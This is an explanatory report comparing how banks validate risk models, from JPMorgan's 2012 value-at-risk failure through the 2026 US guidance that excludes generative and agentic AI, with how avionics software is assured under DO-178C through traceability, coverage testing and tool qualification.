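JPMorgan sent the OCC copies of internal emails about the new VaR model at the time, but the OCC asked no questions and did not investigate it. Banks needed the OCC's approval for VaR models that set their regulatory capital, but not for models used only for internal risk management, so examiners were not required to review it. In November 2012, after the losses, the OCC told the bank that its management of VaR models was "weak" and amounted to an unsafe and unsound practice.

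The Federal Reserve, which supervised the parent company, also missed opportunities to examine the investment office. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) records that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York planned examinations in 2008 and 2010 but carried out neither. The New York Fed was short of staff, and it lost much of its knowledge of the office in a 2011 reorganisation. The inspector general could not say whether either examination would have found the weaknesses.

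### How much the model mattered

JPMorgan accepted that the model had contributed to the losses, and Dimon told Congress that it had allowed the traders to take more risk. Michael Cavanagh, who led the bank's task force, blamed "sloppy implementation" and calculation errors for the model's low figures (as quoted in IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*). But the bank denied that it had changed the model to let the traders take more risk. The task force attributed the losses mainly to a misguided plan to reduce risk-weighted assets and to management failures, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*. The board agreed in substance with the task force and halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013).

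The task force consisted of insiders, and Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, criticised it for going easy on Dimon. When the losses first came out, some outside experts thought VaR was not to blame, while others saw it "more as a willing accomplice", in the words of Risk.net's *JP Morgan’s ‘London whale’ losses spark VAR debate*.

The Senate subcommittee went furthest, and probably too far, in writing that the portfolio could not have tripled without the new model. The traders repeatedly broke limits on other measures of risk, and managers let them carry on. When the old VaR model showed a breach in January, the bank's leaders raised the limit, and they could have raised it again. Traders also hid losses for months by valuing their positions too favourably, which no VaR model would have prevented. Still, if the bank had kept the old model, senior managers would have seen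 the office breach its limit week after week and would have had to keep approving exceptions.

### Whether the reviewers understood the model

The 2011 guidance made effective challenge depend on incentives, competence and influence, and JPMorgan was weak on all of them.

The worst problem was incentives. The man who built and ran the model worked for the trader whose risk it measured. The reviewers were formally independent, but the traders wanted quick approval and nobody pushed as hard for the reviewers to take their time. The task force found some evidence that this pressure sped up the review and might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

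The reviewers understood the calculation process well enough to predict that it would produce errors, which it did, but they still approved the model. They did not understand why the new model gave such low figures, and there is no sign that they tried to find out. Their approval is harder to excuse than their lack of understanding, because they had already done the difficult work of finding the fault.

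The reviewers had enough formal influence, since the bank's VaR models were supposed to have their approval. They gave up that influence by approving the model in return for promises with no deadline. Venkatakrishnan understood his model and defended it to the right people, but he lacked the influence to make the investment office act on it.

JPMorgan therefore had a formal review, with qualified reviewers, written findings and required fixes, but no effective challenge. A supervisor who checked only that the review had taken place would have found no problem. The subcommittee recommended investigating any model change that substantially lowers measured risk. That rule can be applied without understanding the mathematics, and the overnight fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million would have triggered it.

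## The 2026 US bank guidance and its exclusion of generative AI

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new document is 12 pages, a little over half the length of the 2011 guidance. It keeps effective challenge and the main elements of validation but is less specific about both. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

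The OCC withdrew three other documents the same day: its 2021 booklet for examiners, a joint statement on models that detect money laundering, and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The booklet included the OCC's advice on managing AI.

### How the two texts compare

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies theory to produce estimates | Only a "complex" one; simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no theory behind it do not count |
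| Banks covered | No size limit from the Federal Reserve or the OCC | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Varies with the model's purpose, method and rate of change |
| Serious faults found before use | Keep the model out of use, or constrain it tightly, until they are fixed | Consider whether to correct the model and what uses are appropriate |
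| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to follow | "Adequate" |
| Board of directors | Approves policies and reviews them yearly | No specific duties |
| Departing from the guidance | No statement | No supervisory criticism |

The agencies did not define "complex", so each bank has to decide which of its methods qualify. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, concludes that the agencies probably wanted fewer systems to count as models. The change would not have exempted JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model from review. Staff ran that model on spreadsheets, but it applied statistical theory, and the exclusion covers only simple sums.

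Smaller banks can generally rely on their own risk management, unless they have unusually many or complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking. The FDIC's own threshold, set in 2017, was only $1 billion. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the $30 billion threshold matches the OCC's, which now supervises banks below that size as community banks.

The effort a covered bank puts into overseeing a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on it). If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes that would make it material. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce reviewers. But the bank has to understand a model's uses well to classify it correctly, and the people who want to use the model have a reason to call it immaterial.

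The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", which they had not said in 2011. They kept one exception, also in a footnote, that lets supervisors act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC used that second ground against JPMorgan in November 2012, after the losses. An examiner could also use it before a loss, but would have to show that the practice was unsafe or unsound. Previously, pointing out that a bank had ignored the guidance carried weight by itself. SR 26-2 is therefore only advisory when a bank skips a validation and no obvious problem results.

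### What remains of effective challenge

The agencies still want effective challenge to come from people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. The competence and influence criteria are almost unchanged from the 2011 guidance, but independence has replaced incentives.

The 2026 guidance drops the 2011 suggestions about validators' pay and a culture that rewards criticism. It mentions incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest between departments, such as developers and validators. The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the reviewers' place in the organisation.

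JPMorgan's experience supports that last point, since its reviewers' formal independence achieved little. It also suggests that the agencies cut the wrong part of the guidance, because the reviewers' main problem was their incentives.

The timing of validation is also looser. Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but a bank may use a model before validating it, for example because of an urgent business need, if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. JPMorgan's London traders could easily have claimed an urgent need. The 2011 guidance allowed something similar under tighter conditions.

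The 2011 guidance called for documentation that someone new to the model could follow, which was one of the few places where the regulators described what understanding should look like. The 2026 guidance treats documentation mainly as a way to help keep operations going, track recommendations and fix models. Tracking recommendations is valuable, and JPMorgan failed to do it, but a bank can log every open issue with a model that nobody there can explain.

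### Conceptual soundness without a theory

The most important technical change is in how validators assess conceptual soundness, or whether a model's design is justified. They still assess the main modelling choices, assumptions, data selection and the tests developers ran. But the agencies now write that evaluating a model's theory "may be important for some models", while for others it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or benchmark the model against other models.

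Regulators had a good reason for this. A traditional credit model might have ten inputs, each chosen because someone could explain why it should predict default. A machine-learning model might combine hundreds of inputs in ways that no person chose, and there may be no theory of why those combinations predict default. If regulators required such a theory, banks would have to either give up these models or invent a justification afterwards.

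The agencies did not name any particular interpretability measure. A common one is the Shapley value, which divides a prediction among the inputs that led to it. Suppose a model gives an average loan applicant a 5% chance of default and gives one particular applicant 16%. She differs from the average in two ways: she uses most of her available credit, and she has just changed jobs. The model's estimates are:

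| What the model is told about her | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 5% |
| High credit use only | 9% |
| New job only | 6% |
| Both | 16% |

High credit use adds 4 percentage points if it is counted first (from 5% to 9%) and 10 if it is counted after the new job (from 6% to 16%). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 7 points. The new job adds 1 point if counted first and 7 if counted second, so its Shapley value is 4 points. The two values sum to the 11-point gap between her estimate and the 5% average.

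A validator now knows that credit use mattered more, which is useful if, say, the bank's loan officers had assumed the opposite. The figures 7 and 4 don't show that 6 of the 11 points come from the combination of the two facts. They also can't show whether people in her position really default more often or the model has learned a quirk of its training data. A validator would need knowledge of lending, or later evidence on defaults, to find out.

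Benchmarking has a different weakness, which is that two models trained on the same data can make the same mistake and agree perfectly. The 2026 guidance omits the 2011 warning about relying on such agreement, although it lists shared data and assumptions among the sources of a bank's total model risk. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, and would have alerted JPMorgan's reviewers if they had looked for it.

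Both substitutes give a validator more knowledge of how a model behaves and less of why it works. That is probably a reasonable trade-off for the machine-learning models banks now use to score loans, since the alternative is often a theory that nobody believes. But the agencies set no minimum, and they did not say what a bank should do when theory, interpretability measures and benchmarks all give it little confidence in a model.

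### Footnote 3

The agencies said they left out generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's existing risk management and governance practices should guide the controls it puts on anything outside the document's scope. A bank must still choose controls for its AI agents, but it has no official account of what validating an agent would involve.

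Ten days later, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the decision more fully in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (Bowman, 2026). She said supervisors had gradually come to apply the old guidance beyond its original purpose and in unintended ways. The revised version would apply narrowly, to traditional models and basic AI applications. She expected other risk management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, and left open which parts of model risk management should apply to AI.

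The exclusion means that two systems doing the same job can be treated differently. A large bank might assess some loan applications with a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of default, and others with a language model that reads the applicant's documents and recommends a decision. The guidance on validation, monitoring and effective challenge applies to the first model because it is non-generative AI. The language model is outside the guidance, although the bank probably knows less about how it reaches its answers and is less likely to have built it.

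Neither the guidance's definition of a model nor its footnote depends on who built the model. If a bank's AI agents designed and coded a conventional credit scorecard, the guidance would cover the scorecard but not the agents. Validators would still have to examine the main modelling choices and the judgements behind them. The agencies evidently had human developers in mind, since they wrote that the developer's judgement shapes the design, and they gave no advice on how to examine choices that no person made.

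### The promised request for information

In its April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on model risk management, particularly on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December, so there are no responses to weigh. In March 2021, they had asked banks similar questions about governance and controls over AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021).

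The agencies have been more active on technology that banks buy from others. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a draft in September, and the agencies extended the comment period in November. The draft could matter a great deal for AI, because few banks train their own large language models. SR 26-2 recommends that a bank develop an understanding of a vendor's model, including its design and the data behind it, but accepts that the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. This recommendation doesn't apply to the language models that SR 26-2 excludes.

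In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association had already asked, in a comment to the White House science office, for clearer and more risk-based guidance on how model rules apply to AI. CBA (2025) also asked the government to close gaps in AI knowledge among the banking agencies' staff, which it blamed for "ungrounded concerns". A supervisor who doesn't understand an AI system may be too strict as well as too lenient.

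### The examiners' framework of November 2026

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here is the US government's new name for AI, which an executive order introduced that autumn, and does not mean machines that surpass humans. The attached framework describes what examiners might consider when a bank uses AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. The OCC wrote that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already covers the rest.

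Its overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an AI agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests classifying a use of AI by those consequences, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely humans oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

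That is almost the reverse of SR 26-2, which counts a method as a model only if it is complex and excludes rule-based software with no theory behind it. The framework's approach seems better suited to agents, because an examiner can usually find out what an agent has permission to do, even if nobody can explain how it decides.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's 16 components. Several cover two forms of human oversight. With a human "in the loop", someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while someone monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The second form demands a lot of the person monitoring. For example, a payments agent might carry out thousands of transactions an hour, and the person would have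 to recognise a bad pattern quickly enough to stop it.

Explainability, meaning how far people can give reasons for a system's outputs, is one of many factors that may affect the system's risk classification. Others include whether its actions can be reversed and how sensitive its data are. A bank might therefore need stronger controls for an agent it cannot explain, but it would not have to explain the agent before using it. Some principles of model risk management may be "instructive", in Morrison Foerster's summary, but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to systems that change often and can give different answers to the same question.

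Existing laws still apply and sometimes require more. For example, US lenders must give a refused applicant the specific reasons for the decision, whether or not AI made it. A bank could meet this duty by explaining one decision to one person, without understanding the whole system.

The framework sets no enforceable standards, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework is still likely to influence banks, since most will want to prepare for the questions their examiners may ask. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

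*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published their own examination questions and risk tiers for AI in September.

### Rules in Britain and Canada, and advice from Basel

Other countries have kept AI inside their rules on model risk. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Its definition of a model is broader than the US agencies' because it includes qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes credit assessments could qualify. Banks grade their models by importance and complexity, and may treat a model as more complex if it is hard to explain. Such a model can then face more intensive validation, and if its weaknesses persist, the bank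 is expected to adjust its outputs or restrict its use.

Canada's Guideline E-23, issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and will cover banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Institutions will have to consider explainability when managing a model, with more scrutiny for riskier models. The guideline does not prohibit models that nobody can fully explain.

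The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, addressed the problem in *Managing explanations* (2025). The paper points out that existing rules mostly require explainability only by implication, and that complex AI may not be able to meet them. Techniques such as Shapley values help, but their explanations can be inaccurate or unstable. The paper suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the added risk. If a bank uses such a model to calculate its capital, supervisors could limit the model to certain types of exposure or set a floor on the result.

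| | What happens when a model can't be explained |
|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 (non-generative models) | Interpretability measures or benchmarks may stand in for a review of theory |
| US, OCC framework (mainly generative and agentic AI) | Examiners may treat it as a higher risk; banks have no new duty |
| UK, SS1/23 | The model can be graded as more complex, which brings closer validation and possible limits on use |
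| Canada, E-23 (from May 2027) | The institution manages it as part of the model's risk, with more scrutiny where the risk is greater |
| Financial Stability Institute (advice only) | Acceptable if performance justifies it, with limits on use or a floor under capital |

None of these regulators requires a full explanation of a model before a bank can use it. The main difference from the United States is that banks in Britain and Canada can't exempt a system from the model rules just because it is generative. The capital floor is the most interesting alternative because it limits how far a wrong answer can reduce the bank's capital, even if everyone has misunderstood the model.

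The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial regulators, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI and planned to finish its report by the end of the year (Bowman, 2026, *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*).

### Whether the exclusion was a mistake

The agencies and the banking industry see the exclusion as removing rules that did not fit. The OCC (2026) presented the whole revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. The Bank Policy Institute, quoted by PYMNTS, had complained that examiners sometimes applied outdated expectations to AI, which made banks hesitate to adopt it even to fight fraudsters who were already using it. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

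The argument for this view is substantial. A bank that uses a vendor's language model cannot review the theory behind it and may not know what data trained it, and the vendor may update the model before the bank finishes validating it. If examiners demanded a full validation anyway, banks would produce long documents of little value or leave the technology to less regulated competitors.

An opinion piece in American Banker accepts part of this argument. It agrees that the 2011 guidance suited statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption, but it objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner and an independent validator. AI agents often work in networks where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread before anyone knows which agent made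 it. The piece cites a Deloitte report finding that nearly three-quarters of companies plan to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while only 21% have a mature way of governing them. It proposes testing whether a bank could name the person accountable for every agent in a critical process without first making a phone call. Passing this test would be a good start, but the accountable person might still not understand the agent.

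Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

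Others think the gap is smaller than it looks. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argues that banks still have to confront the risks, even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, thinks examiners already have usable tools. According to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI by October, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious AI-related disruption.

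The agencies excluded generative AI because it is novel and changing rapidly, but this justifies only part of the exclusion. It is a good reason to drop a review of theory, or to avoid prescribing tests that would soon be out of date, but it hardly justifies dropping effective challenge. However it works, a language model that approves loans needs a well-informed critic with the standing to get it withdrawn at least as much as a scorecard does. The agencies could have kept the principle of effective challenge for all AI and left the methods open. The OCC's November framework lists independent challenge among its 16 components, but only as something for examiners to consider.

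## How avionics software is traced from requirement to machine code

Aviation authorities judge flight software mainly by having developers account for every part of a program, from the requirement that justifies it down to the machine code. They have to make this judgment before the software carries passengers. A bank can compare a credit model's forecasts with later defaults and replace the model if it does badly, but aviation authorities can't learn about flight software this way, because the failures they most want to prevent are extremely rare and can kill everyone on board.

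### Why testing is not enough

Regulators want a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, the risk adds up across a fleet. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years fly 90 million hours in total, so a system that only just met the target would have roughly a 9% chance of causing a disaster somewhere in the fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes a similar estimate and adds that an airliner is likely to have many such systems.

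How long would a test have to run to show that software meets this target? Suppose the software fails at a constant rate of r per hour, so that its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below r needs a failure-free run so long that software failing at rate r would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

- e^(−rt) = 0.05
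- rt = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
- t ≈ 3 / r

If r is one in a billion, t is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same multiple.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli rejected the obvious shortcuts to measuring software reliability, including running many copies at once. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would still take 114 years on average to produce a single failure.

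Another shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each of three versions failed on one input in a million, and their failures were independent, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But the failures aren't independent, because people find the same problems hard. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

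Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation and the program that marks the results are right. Ladkin describes developers who assured their assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Even a billion hours of testing without a jammer would not have revealed this dependence.

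Testing is still necessary, but it supports claims several orders of magnitude weaker than the target. Any further confidence has to come from knowing how the software works and how people made it.

### The standard and its legal standing

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. A joint committee of two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote it between 2005 and 2011, and EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The first edition appeared in 1982. The committee behind an early edition considered setting a maximum probability of software error but decided against it. Littlewood and Strigini quote its reason, which was that the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary degree. The committee instead set objectives for how developers should plan, build and check their software.

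The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with the airworthiness regulations but does not require it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) requires a developer who chooses DO-178C to follow it in all applicable respects and meet every objective for the software's level. Europe's regulator, EASA, takes the same approach in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). In Europe, a developer who prefers another method must show that it makes the software equally safe and get EASA's approval for each product.

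On paper, this resembles the "should" of the US bank guidance, but ignoring it has different consequences. A bank can use a model without first asking its supervisor. A manufacturer needs approval for the aircraft or equipment that contains the software, so unmet objectives can delay the product.

Outsiders have trouble studying the standard because RTCA charges for it. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) was written by researchers who joined RTCA to read the standard.

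### Five levels of assurance

Before developers apply DO-178C, safety engineers work out the worst that could happen if the software went wrong. Their answer sets its design assurance level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker | Code coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
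| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every decision comes out both true and false |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The totals appear in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) and in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The counts of independent checks come only from Rapita, which sells testing tools, and may be too high. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that sets out the reasoning implicit in DO-178C, lists 13 independent checks at Level B, not counting quality assurance.

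An independent checker is someone other than the person who produced the item. Independence matters most at Level A, the strictest level, which by Rapita's count has only two more objectives than Level B but 12 more independent checks.

The number of objectives increases most between Levels D and C. At Level D, which applies to minor systems, developers check the main requirements and test the finished program against them. They don't have to trace those requirements to the source code, as *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) notes, and the FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design. For major systems (Level C) and above, developers must also write down the detailed design and show that the code follows it, which in effect requires understanding the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

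The later checks depend on the software level being right. If safety engineers underestimate a danger and assign the software to Level D, nobody will have to examine the code that could cause a crash.

### One requirement, followed down and back up

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from an airliner's wings after landing. They destroy the remaining lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. They could be disastrous if they opened fully in flight, so suppose that the software controlling them is at Level A. One invented requirement might develop like this:

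| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The ground spoilers open only when the aircraft is on the ground |
| High-level requirement | The software opens the spoilers if both main landing gear legs carry weight, or if the wheels are turning faster than 70 knots |
| Low-level requirement | Every 20 milliseconds, set Open to true if Left and Right are both true, or if Fast is true; otherwise set it to false |
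| Source code | `Open := (Left and Right) or Fast;` |
| Object code | The processor instructions that a compiler produces from that line |
| One of the tests | With weight on the left leg only and the wheels at 40 knots, the spoilers stay shut |

The engineers responsible for the whole aircraft or system write the system requirement. Software developers write the high-level requirement, which describes what the program must do, and the low-level requirement, which is detailed enough for a programmer to write source code directly from it. A compiler then translates the source code into object code, and a linker joins the pieces into the program that runs on the aircraft.

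People check each step. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven checks that high-level requirements must pass at Levels A and B. The requirements must comply with the system requirements, trace to them, be accurate and consistent, suit the computer the software will run on, follow the project's own standards, and be verifiable. Any algorithms must also be accurate. A requirement to "open the spoilers promptly" would not be verifiable, because no test could settle whether the software had met it.

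In that project, a management tool shows all seven objectives as 100% fulfilled. A display like this could tempt people to manage by ticking boxes, but *Beyond Tradition* (2023) reports that the committee told readers not to treat its tables of objectives as checklists.

Developers also keep records that link each item to the ones above and below it. They can trace a requirement down to check that it was implemented and tested, or trace a line of code up to see why it exists. An engineer who wants to change the 70-knot threshold can use the same records to find the code and tests that the change affects.

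Some requirements don't trace to a higher-level requirement. In the example, no one had asked for the calculation to happen every 20 milliseconds. A designer might also decide to ignore any wheel-speed signal that lasts less than a tenth of a second, in case it is electrical noise. DO-178C calls such additions derived requirements. They are often sensible, but a reviewer has no higher-level requirement to check them against.

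Developers must therefore send derived requirements back to the safety engineers, who might find that a delay of a tenth of a second matters on a short runway. The 2011 revision strengthened this exchange by adding feedback paths between the people responsible for the system and those responsible for its software, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014).

### Code that nobody asked for

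Suppose a programmer adds a maintenance mode that lets mechanics open the spoilers by pressing two buttons together, and tells nobody. Code still implements every requirement and every test still passes, but a pilot might open the spoilers in flight by pressing the same two buttons.

Ladkin warns of this kind of hidden mode when he discusses software with a long record of good service. If nobody entered the mode during those years, the record contains no evidence about it.

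Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes how developers first confirm that their tests cover every requirement, then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. The tests for the spoiler requirements would never involve pressing the two buttons, so the maintenance mode would show up as code that had not run.

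If the tests don't reach some of the code, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. The developers then add tests, write the missing requirement or delete the code. They can keep deliberately deactivated code, such as an option for another customer, if they show that it can't run by accident.

This works only if testers write the tests from the requirements. If they instead read the code and wrote a test for each part, the maintenance mode would have its own test and pass it.

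Unwanted functions can also enter after the programmer has finished. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, studied this at Boeing for the FAA across five stages: high-level requirements, design, source code, object code and the final executable program. A function can be present or absent at each stage, which gives 32 combinations. The stages all match in only two of these, where the function is present at every stage or absent from every stage.

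Compilers cause some mismatches by adding instructions that the programmer did not write. In C++, for example, a compiler can add instructions that clear away parts of a data structure once the program has finished with it. Coverage measured on the source code cannot show whether the tests ran these additions. At Level A, developers must therefore compare the object code with the source, identify anything the compiler added, and verify that it is correct.

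Chilenski and Kurtz wrote under the previous edition, DO-178B, which also limited this duty to Level A. They argued that software using certain features of object-oriented languages such as C++ and Java also needed either the same comparison or coverage measured on both kinds of code at Levels B and C.

### Four tests for one decision

Running a line of code doesn't show that it is right. The decision in the spoiler software has the form (A and B) or C, where A means that the left leg carries weight, B that the right leg does, and C that the wheels are turning fast. Each condition can be true (T) or false (F), so there are eight combinations.

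At Level C, any one of the eight would satisfy the coverage rule, because the line runs whatever the inputs are. At Level B, the developers need at least one test that opens the spoilers and one that leaves them shut. TTF and FTF would meet that requirement, but a faulty program that checked only the left leg would pass both.

Modified condition/decision coverage, which Level A requires, closes this gap. Each condition must be shown to change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

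| Test | A: left leg loaded | B: right leg loaded | C: wheels fast | Spoilers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters. In the same way, TTF and TFF show that B matters, and TFF and TFT show that C matters. The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten separate conditions has 1,024 combinations, but developers can often cover it with 11 tests.

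Some developers prefer to measure coverage on the object code, where the processor evaluates the conditions one at a time and skips any that can no longer affect the result. Chilenski and Kurtz found that taking every branch in the object code is not generally equivalent to isolating the effect of each condition. In this example, TTF, TFT and FTF take every branch both ways, but no two of those tests isolate the effect of B or C.

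Full coverage doesn't prove that the decision is right. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes A and (B or C). All four tests in the table still give the expected answers, and the same pairs still isolate each condition, so the coverage report shows 100%.

The two versions differ only when A is false and C is true. If an aircraft touched down on its right wheels first, with those wheels spinning, the faulty version would not deploy the spoilers until the left leg took some weight. Replacing the test TFT with FTT would expose the mistake, but the coverage rule accepts either. A good tester would probably find it anyway, because the requirement makes wheel speed sufficient by itself, and the natural way to test that is with neither leg loaded. A reviewer who compared the code with the low-level requirement should find it too. Coverage is best used to check how thorough the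 tests are, and it can't replace people who understand what the code is for.

It is less useful still for neural networks, whose behaviour depends mainly on learned numbers, as *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) found.

### Trusting tools and proofs

Developers use software tools to generate code, run tests and measure coverage, and nobody could repeat all of that work by hand. DO-330, a companion standard to DO-178C, sets out how to qualify a tool, meaning how to show that it can be trusted. Developers generally have to qualify a tool if nobody checks its output and it replaces, reduces or automates work that DO-178C requires.

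The evidence needed to qualify a software tool depends on the harm the tool could do. For Level A software, a code generator whose output is not checked needs the strictest of five grades of qualification, with evidence comparable to that for the flight software itself, because it can introduce errors into that software. A coverage tool usually needs the lightest grade, because it can only fail to detect errors that are already there.

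Qualifying a tool still requires human understanding, because someone has to specify what the tool should do and examine the evidence that it does it. But they can do this once for a tool that will then process thousands of lines of code.

Developers seldom qualify their compilers, which are large and change often. They test the compiled program instead, and at Level A they also compare it with the source. They can use a tool they don't fully understand if they check its output.

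DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a design or program has a stated property. The FAA explained in 2013 that such supplements can add, delete or modify the objectives in DO-178C. A proof can therefore replace some reviews and tests. Before the committee finished DO-333, its formal methods group considered work by the University of York and the company QinetiQ on when a proof is at least as convincing as the tests it replaces.

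Proofs are useful because they cover every input. Someone could test all eight combinations of the spoiler conditions in a minute, but a program with ten 32-bit numbers as inputs has about 10^96 combinations. A proof can show that none of them opens the spoilers in flight. A reviewer who trusts the proof checker can skip steps of the proof, but still needs to understand exactly what property the proof establishes and what it assumes.

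Littlewood and Strigini raised two problems with proofs in 1993. The first is that people and programs can make mistakes in them, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second, deeper problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a proof that the spoilers stay shut unless the wheels are turning faster than 70 knots would give little assurance of safety if the wheel sensor gave false readings in heavy rain.

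### What a complete set of traces proves

If every link is sound, traceability and the related checks show that the program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Few organisations outside aviation could show as much for their own software, but the requirements themselves could still be wrong.

In the spoiler example, an aircraft could land on a flooded runway in a crosswind, with one leg touching down before the other and the wheels sliding over the water without turning. All the conditions for opening the spoilers would then be false or incomplete, so the spoilers would stay shut when the pilots need them most. The code is correct, the coverage is full and every trace is in place, but the high-level requirement is wrong because its author assumed that an aircraft on the ground would have either both legs loaded or its wheels spinning.

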